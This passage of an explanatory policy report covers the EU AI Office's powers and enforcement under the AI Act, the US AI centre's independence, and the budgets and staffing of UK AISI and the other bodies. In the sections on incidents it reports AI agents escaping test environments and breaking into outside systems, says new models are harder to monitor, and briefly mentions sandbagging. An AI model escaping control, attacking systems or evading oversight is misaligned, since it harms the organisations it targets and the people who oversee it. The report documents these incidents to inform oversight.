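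There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. The more immediate risk is that results stay secret, and the reported pause in June makes that a realistic concern. Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI, so one of the officials due to supervise the centre's staff has already tried to limit another government's testing.

The centre was already subject to political control. Lutnick rewrote its mandate in 2025 and could do so again, and his department removed Burns without a detailed public explanation. Moving the centre closer to the White House would replace that source of control with another, or add a second. UK AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office and still published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so closeness to the head of government does not by itself prevent open reporting. The centre could gain influence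 and remain as useful to the public if its new supervisors let it publish its findings on American models as well as Chinese ones.

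## What can the EU AI Office require of a developer?

The EU AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents, open a model to testing, reduce its risks or take it off the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine. Legally, these powers belong to the European Commission. According to the definition included in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of part of the AI Act, the Office is a function of the Commission, so the Act's references to the Office are references to the Commission.

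The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the main duties, powers and fines for general-purpose models unchanged. It also gave the Office stronger powers over products that a company builds on its own model.

### Which models the rules cover

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, audio, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model also has systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on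 the EU market and can spread widely.

A common way to estimate the training compute of a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and active parameters are those it uses for any one token. The factor of six arises because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion active parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

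6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This model is presumed to have systemic risk. With 20 billion active parameters and the same data, it would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would count only as a general-purpose model. The formula covers the main training run, but the legal total also includes later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data.

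The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The larger model in the example would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through its training, but its developer would know this in advance from the training plan. The AI Office can therefore learn that a model exists well before its release.

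The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. If it does, the provider can later ask for a reassessment.

The European threshold is public and doesn't depend on a particular danger, whereas the American threshold for covered frontier models is classified and concerns only hacking. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance but an imperfect guide to danger. UK AISI's persuasion study found that a small model with special training could rival a much larger one, and such a model could use far fewer than 10²⁵ operations in training. The Commission could still designate it, but would first have to find out about it.

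### Where and when the rules apply

The duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The duties therefore don't seem to apply to a model that a company offers only to American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, until the company offers it in the EU.

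The rules still apply to a company that sells a chatbot but not the model behind it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into a product on the market also counts as placing the model on the market. The rules exempt some models that a company uses only internally, but not models with systemic risk.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before release. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes the relevant recital, a passage that explains the purpose of the law. People have since disagreed about how far this exclusion protects a frontier model still in testing.

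The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not get this extension.

### Duties under the Act

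Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give certain information to authorities and to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. A Chinese or American company that publishes the weights of a frontier model in Europe therefore has the same safety duties as one that keeps them private.

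Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
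- protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on from attack.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of risks covers cyber-attacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents. A provider therefore can't meet its duties by testing only for hacking.

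Article 55 does not specify how many tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice is meant to give providers more specific guidance.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and submitted it to the Commission on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk, sets out the duties in Article 55 as a series of steps.

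The provider first writes a safety framework, a general plan for judging and controlling the risks of its models. The framework defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of seriousness, often based on what a model can do. It also explains which tiers the provider considers acceptable and what protections it will use.

The provider then applies this plan to each model. It must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. In many cases it also needs independent external evaluators to assess the model. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must take further measures before going ahead.

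The provider records the results in a model report for the AI Office. In the report, the provider describes the model and its tests, and explains why it thinks the model is safe enough to release.

| What the provider must send | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | The provider must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then send it within five business days |
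| Model report | By release; up to 15 business days later in some cases, if the provider sends an interim report |
| Report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Report of a death | 10 days |
| Report of serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
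| Updates on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| Final incident report | Within 60 days of the incident's resolution |

The deadlines for first incident reports generally run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider that investigates slowly may therefore have longer to report, although it also has a duty to look for incidents.

The Code leaves the first judgement about acceptable risk to the developer. So did the safety rules that developers had already written for themselves, such as those under which OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking. But the Code also requires the developer to explain its reasoning to a regulator, which can question it.

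### Signatories and other providers

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but it does not cover the safety of frontier models.

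A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. It must show that it meets them by what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means", and the Commission expects it to file a report explaining how it intends to comply. It can do this by comparing its measures with those in the Code and justifying the differences. The AI Office is likely to ask such a provider more questions because it starts with less information about the provider's methods.

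Signing a code does not protect a company from enforcement. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. The European Parliament and Council noted that codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission does not have to assume that a signatory is obeying the law. It must, however, take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The main benefits of signing are a clearer route to compliance and possibly a smaller fine.

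### Release without a licence

A provider can release a model without a licence from the AI Office. It must notify the Commission and meet its duties, but it does not have to wait for the Office to read its documents, test the model or approve the launch. Under the Code, the Office may receive the model report on the day the provider releases the model, or later.

Once the delayed rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, EU law will require an outside assessment of some of those systems before they go on the market. The 2026 amendments make the AI Office responsible for these assessments if the system's provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, though the model itself needs no such assessment.

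The AI Office can therefore make a developer act, but it has no guarantee that a model will be tested before release. UK AISI's position is almost the reverse.

### How an investigation can begin

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative or in response to an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcing the Act. The panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* in The Brussels Times.

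Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers of investigation, but it is not obliged to.

The panel is a useful check on the Office because it is independent. A regulator under political pressure might prefer to leave a large American company alone, and a reasoned alert from the panel would make it harder for officials to claim they did not know about a problem. The panel itself can't impose anything on a provider.

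Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry. The Commission has also set up a tool for whistleblowers, who may know about failures that a company left out of its reports.

Before using its formal powers, the Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. This can resolve a misunderstanding without a formal case, but the Office is not required to do it.

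### Requests for information

The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the mildest formal power, the request for information. The Commission can ask for the documents that a provider must keep under the Act, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

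Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The Commission sent its first requests in August 2026.

Unlike UK AISI, the Commission can demand information about how a company trained its model if it needs this to check compliance. For example, it might want to know whether the company correctly estimated its training compute.

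### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model itself, either to check whether a provider is complying when the information from earlier requests is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

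The Office does not need an alert to investigate systemic risks. It also does not have to request information first, which could save time if a new model appeared to be dangerous.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can demand access through an API, as an ordinary business customer would have, or go much further and ask for:

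- the source code and the model's weights;
- the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running;
- the same levels of access as the provider's own employees.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand a company's weights without a reason tied to that evaluation. But the provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. This matters for the kinds of test described earlier, because a low token limit or missing records of a model's reasoning can make the results much less informative.

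The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could see the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly or recruit others through an open call. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

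On paper, the AI Office can require much deeper access than any known agreement gives UK AISI or the US centre. The voluntary agreements have a practical advantage, though, because a developer can offer a model before release without waiting for a legal decision.

### Changes, restrictions and recalls

If the Office finds a problem, the Commission can ask the provider to fix it. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure:

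- steps to comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first of these does not mention Article 55, which contains the special safety duties. The Commission will therefore usually need an evaluation with a worrying result before it can make a provider add safeguards against a systemic risk. The wording does not require an evaluation for restricting or withdrawing a model, but any such measure must be "necessary and appropriate".

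The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider for failing to carry them out. During a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer its own remedy. The Commission can then make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. This could be faster than a dispute, if the Office can check whether the provider keeps its commitment.

Withdrawing a model that runs on the provider's own servers would, in practice, cut off customers in the EU. A withdrawal order would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

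The Commission also gave itself an emergency power in the July regulation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that looks sufficient before a full investigation. This is the closest the European rules come to a power to stop a release, but it does not create a general approval system.

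The legal basis for interim measures may be open to challenge because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention them. The Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, so a provider could argue that the Commission went beyond that mandate. The Commission could reply that it needs a quick way to make its existing powers over the market effective. Until a court decides, it's safer to treat the power as available but untested.

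### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
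|---|---|---|
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of turnover. For the smaller firm in the table, €15 million is 7.5% of turnover. The Act gives small firms a lower maximum for some other infringements, but not under Article 101. The Commission must still set a proportionate fine, based on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

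For the larger company, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of turnover. A company might risk a fine that large if it expected an early release to win many customers. Losing access to the European market could cost it far more, so the power to restrict a model may deter the largest developers more than the fine does.

### The provider's rights

Article 94 gives providers procedural rights. The authority must generally explain the grounds for a measure and give the provider at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect, unless urgency makes this impossible.

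Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full versions of the documents on file, under strict confidentiality terms.

The company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase gives a company some reason not to appeal automatically.

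These safeguards make a wrongful fine less likely, but they take time. Frontier developers sometimes release a successor within a few months, so a model may be obsolete before the Commission decides the case. The case could still matter if the provider used the same methods for its newer models.

The Commission can close a case if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen a closed case if the company supplied misleading information or broke a binding promise, or if the model's systemic risks changed significantly.

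### Products built on a provider's own model

The Act calls an AI product an AI system, and the Office has some powers over systems that it lacks over the models inside them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI builds on its own models. Since the 2026 amendments, the Office has had sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model.

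| | General-purpose models | Systems built on the provider's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Requests with fines for failing to comply | Voluntary requests, or binding decisions |
| Technical access | API, source code, weights and other access suited to the evaluation | Orders to give access to the system and explain it |
| Inspections | No express power in Articles 91 to 93 | Office staff may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms |
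| Daily penalties for delay | No express power to impose them | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

A daily penalty puts pressure on a company that keeps stalling. A company with €40 billion in annual turnover could owe up to about €5.5 million for each day it delays. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" for model providers in passing, but it gives the Commission power to impose only fines.

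Even for products, the Office could inspect only premises in the EU, not the American headquarters where companies do much of their work on frontier models. It must also connect an inspection to the rules for the product, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

The Office might still be able to use information from such an inspection in a case about the underlying model. Under the amendments, the Office may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules for models are part of the same regulation. This reading is plausible, but a provider could object that the Office had inspected the product to get around its narrower powers over models.

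## How has the EU AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

By early December 2026, the EU AI Office had used only its mildest formal power, requesting information. It had sent a first round of requests to more than 30 companies and a second round to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not announced a model evaluation, ordered a provider to change or withdraw a model, or fined anyone. But the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

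The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Office's first choice for checking compliance. The Office has held these dialogues since August 2025 and planned to continue them, using its formal powers where talks were not enough.

### The first requests

The Office most probably sent its first requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) fits that date, as it reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mondaq's date of 29 August must therefore be too late.

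The confusion probably comes from how the news spread. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August. The Commission gave journalists more details on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

In one group of requests, about safety and security, the Office asked companies what protections they had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored the models after release. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen later said the questions arose partly from what she saw as a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough, AWP reported.

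The other group of requests concerned training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, these went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright law. Because the Office targeted companies that had stayed out of the talks, other providers now have a practical reason to take part.

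It isn't clear how many companies received the safety questions. The Commission's spokesman said more than 30 companies received requests overall, while Mondaq gives that figure for the copyright group alone. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, but the Commission did not publish a list. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients on 9 October.

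### Could a company refuse to answer?

Mätzler reports that the documents sent in August were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules for products such as chatbots, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. To oblige the company to answer, the Commission must adopt a formal decision.

Article 91, which covers requests about models, does not make this distinction. A provider that ignores any such request risks a fine.

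The August requests concerned model providers' duties, so Article 91 probably governs them despite their title, and the Commission did not need a formal decision to make them binding. A company that refused might still have argued that the word "simple" led it to think a reply was voluntary. That argument may never arise over these requests, because Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers.

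### Questions about the summer's incidents

The Office sent its detailed questions about the summer's incidents separately. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to the Financial Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

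Some later coverage treated the August requests as questions about these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office sent requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. But in the same account Virkkunen describes the requests as covering security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the first round.

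Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, dates the questions to October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she gave it on the record three days after the event, though Bloomberg's sources may have meant an earlier contact.

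In its new questions, the Office asked how many incidents had happened, which models were involved, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That would be a problem for outside testers as well as for developers.

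Virkkunen said that the two companies had reported incidents to the Office, but that the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The reporting rules are weak here because the deadlines start only when a provider learns of its model's involvement. A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore have nothing to report, and further questions can bring out only what it already knows.

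### Do the rules cover a model in testing?

Bot Mutiny relays a Euronews report that the incidents happened during tests, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Office can act on the incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

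A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

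Scannell has a good textual argument, because the Act excludes research and development before release. If an unreleased model falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, the duties attached to such models would not seem to apply to its tests, wherever the agent ends up.

The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks linked to the development of their models, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) notes. It would be odd for that duty to exclude what happens in a provider's own laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar argument, that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A provider could answer that the article applies only once a model is on the market, and then covers risks left over from its development.

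The official's position would also make the law depend partly on luck. Two companies could run equally careless tests, and the Office could act only against the one whose agent escaped and reached Europe. The Office would usually have to wait for an escape before acting on a badly designed test.

The answers to some of the questions sent in November could help decide whether the Act applies. If none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had a link to the EU, the official's argument would be much weaker in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. It also matters which models were tested, because the research exclusion covers models before release. A company could not easily rely on it if the model in a test was already on sale in Europe.

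The July incidents took place before the Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August, although the duties had applied for almost a year. A company could argue that the Commission may not penalise it for anything that happened before that date.

The Commission may be able to avoid part of this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market, and the first round of questions was about security, external testing and monitoring, which are duties for released models. If the answers reveal failures in these duties, the Commission could bring a case without proving that the Act covers an escaped test agent. If it relies on the broader interpretation instead, that could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico.

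### Advice from the scientific panel

Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October. According to Punto Informatico, she spoke about incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had lost control of agents. The targets included companies and European, Australian and American websites. These incidents far outnumbered the two cases that have dominated the legal debate.

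According to Euronews' account of the meeting, the experts warned that leading developers were investing in increasingly powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices remained inadequate. They feared that many incidents were going unreported, and said that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended. Euronews does not give the evidence behind these warnings.

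Punto Informatico says that the Office sent its requests on the experts' advice. Advice from the October meeting can't have prompted the first round of requests, which had gone out more than six weeks earlier. It could have prompted the second round, which came four weeks after the meeting and dealt with the same worry about missing reports. The panel is not publicly known to have issued a qualified alert about any model.

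Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. National governments had insisted on quotas: every member state was to have at least one expert, and 48 of the 60 members had to come from the EU or four associated countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country could supply someone with deep knowledge of advanced AI. He wanted more people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that build them.

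The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. His work includes testing and evaluating models. In September, the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, but would not say which versions of their models it had in mind.

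### Complaints and whistleblowers

When enforcement began, the Office opened three ways for outsiders to report a suspected breach (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains how the three differ.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
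| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI products that the Office supervises | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider, such as engineers and contractors | General-purpose models, and AI products that the Office supervises | Yes |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | The model provider's duties under the Act | Not stated |

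Someone who uses the complaint tool must give proof of identity, contact details, a description of what happened and the country where it happened. The Office treats the complaint as confidential and can pass it to a national authority.

The complaint tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so an organisation attacked by an escaped agent can't use it to complain that the developer failed to control the model's risks. The downstream channel does cover those duties, but only companies that build products on the model can use it.

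The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for finding unreported incidents. Employees can anonymously send a report through a secure inbox, follow its progress and answer the Office's questions. No enforcement case is publicly known to have started with any of these tools.

### From questions to proceedings

On 4 December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The small French site KultureGeek says the replies arrived on 24 November, a date that other reports do not give. Opening formal proceedings would mean only that the Commission suspects a breach.

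In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to use every step the law provides, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the EU needs to be able to check what developers tell it, for example about their computing power and test results. This criticism is fair, because the Office has so far only asked questions and still depends on the companies' own answers.

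A formal case could anger the US government. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission has nevertheless penalised American companies under other laws. In July 2026 it imposed penalties of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security in August that he expected orders to correct problems to outnumber major fines in the first year, as happened in the early days of EU data protection law.

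## Do these bodies have the staff, money and computing power for the work?

Of the three bodies, only UK AISI clearly has the means to test several frontier models a year in depth. The US centre has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, while the EU AI Office has to supervise dozens of companies as well as examine their models. Computing power seems to be a smaller problem than staff. All three bodies need people who can design hard tests and interpret the results, and AI companies can pay those people far more.

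### Budgets

In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The New York Times had given the same US figure in May. DSIT (2025) planned to give UK AISI £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. At the exchange rate The New York Times used for British salaries, about $1.34 to the pound, £60 million is about $81 million, or about eight times the US centre's funding.

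In June 2026, AISI still gave its funding as £66 million a year, although the lower figure had already taken effect. The New York Times also mentions £360 million of government money. That sum must cover several years, because the plans for 2025/26 to 2029/30 total only £306 million.

The plan was to cut funding by 9% and then freeze it, while the department's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. If inflation were 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT said the money was enough to "maintain current operations". It also warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between programmes and years.

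The government changed course a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October, but did not specify the period it would cover. It spreads new money for the AI Economics Institute over three years. If UK AISI's £120 million were also spread evenly over three financial years, starting in 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

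| Body and year | Budget | In dollars | Multiple of the US budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, 2026 | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | $89 million | 8.9 |
| UK AISI, 2026/27 plan | £60 million | $81 million | 8.1 |
| UK AISI, 2027/28, if the extra money covers three years | £100 million | $134 million | 13.4 |

The American figure understates what the US government can bring to a test, because the centre can call on specialists from other agencies through its taskforce, and those agencies presumably pay them. But the centre can't direct these specialists as it does its own staff. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

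Britain is also paying for related work outside UK AISI. HM Treasury announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure's computer systems. Both could act on the institute's warnings, but neither has the job of testing frontier models.

### Staff

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report DSIT (2026) published in July. Many web pages still list about 30, a figure from May 2024, when the institute reported that its technical team had passed 30 researchers. One page on the institute's own website still gave that figure alongside news from February 2026.

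UK AISI's total headcount is less certain. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but it may have counted only technical staff and left out the policy, operations and strategy teams. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* says that the institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. This figure is informed but rather loose, since the foundation was describing the career of Brigit Goebelbecker, whom it had just hired from the institute.

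Not all of the technical staff test new models. In 2026 the institute also published work on how much AI helps people with office tasks, whether chatbots say they are machines when users ask, and how to make AI models of proteins safer. The institute has reason not to move those researchers to the next frontier release, because its job is to inform the government about many kinds of risk and an expert on persuasion can't simply switch to attacking computer networks.

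The US centre could employ only about 51 people if it spent its whole budget on salaries and paid everyone about $195,000, the most that ordinary staff at UK AISI can earn. Spending on equipment and overheads would reduce that number, while lower salaries or staff on loan would raise it. In a body of about that size, a few resignations can remove most of the knowledge of a subject. The Associated Press reports that people have left the centre, and the plan to move three senior officials to the White House would take away more of its experience unless they kept working on tests.

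### Pay and recruitment

UK AISI pays its staff, other than senior leaders, no more than £145,000 a year. According to The New York Times, many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and some described the job as a government "tour of duty".

If the pay limit were raised, the institute could afford to make particular jobs more attractive, but it cannot match the companies' pay for all its technical staff. Paying 100 technical staff the present maximum would cost £14.5 million a year, about a quarter of the planned budget. Paying each of them £1.5 million, or about $2 million, would cost £150 million a year, two and a half times the whole budget. Even the extra £120 million would not cover one year of that.

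So the institute has to compete on other grounds. It can offer researchers the chance to examine unreleased models from several rival companies, which no single developer can. It also recruits people from universities and the intelligence agencies who have not worked for a developer. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. In 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit where the companies are based.

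Staff on tours of duty also leave eventually. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. His successor, Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, already knew the institute because he had helped to set it up. A specialist can be harder to replace if nobody else understands how a test works. The institute reduces that risk by writing its methods into shared software, and in June 2026 it released an engineering playbook with parts of the technical system behind its tests.

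### Computing power

AISI has priority access to public computing through the AI Research Resource, a national programme of supercomputers for AI research, and through a second programme to build a larger machine. The two programmes are worth more than £1.5 billion in total, but AISI cannot spend that money itself and does not say how many hours of computing it receives.

These machines are most useful for open-weight models and for experiments such as the auditing game on sandbagging. They help much less with testing closed models, which run on the developer's computers.

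For closed models, the cost of running a test depends largely on the price of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so 12 runs at that price would cost about $2,000. The institute also spent five months preparing the range, with outside help. Five months' salary for just one specialist on the maximum pay is about £60,000, roughly 40 times the cost of the tokens.

The balance could change as models take on longer tasks. If an agent used 5 billion tokens on work that takes a person a week, they would cost about $11,500 at the price per token of the Zero Energy runs, and 12 attempts would cost about $138,000. Twenty tasks of that length would cost:

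20 × 12 × $11,500 ≈ $2.8 million

That is more than a quarter of the US centre's annual budget but only about 3% of UK AISI's. The estimate assumes that prices stay the same. A developer may give testers free use of its model, but testers who rely on this also depend on the developer's judgement of how much testing is enough.

The institute has released a tool called optstop to save computing power. It keeps running tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those where more runs would add little. This is sensible for comparing average scores, but less so for finding a rare and serious failure, which may appear only after many harmless runs.

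### The amount of work

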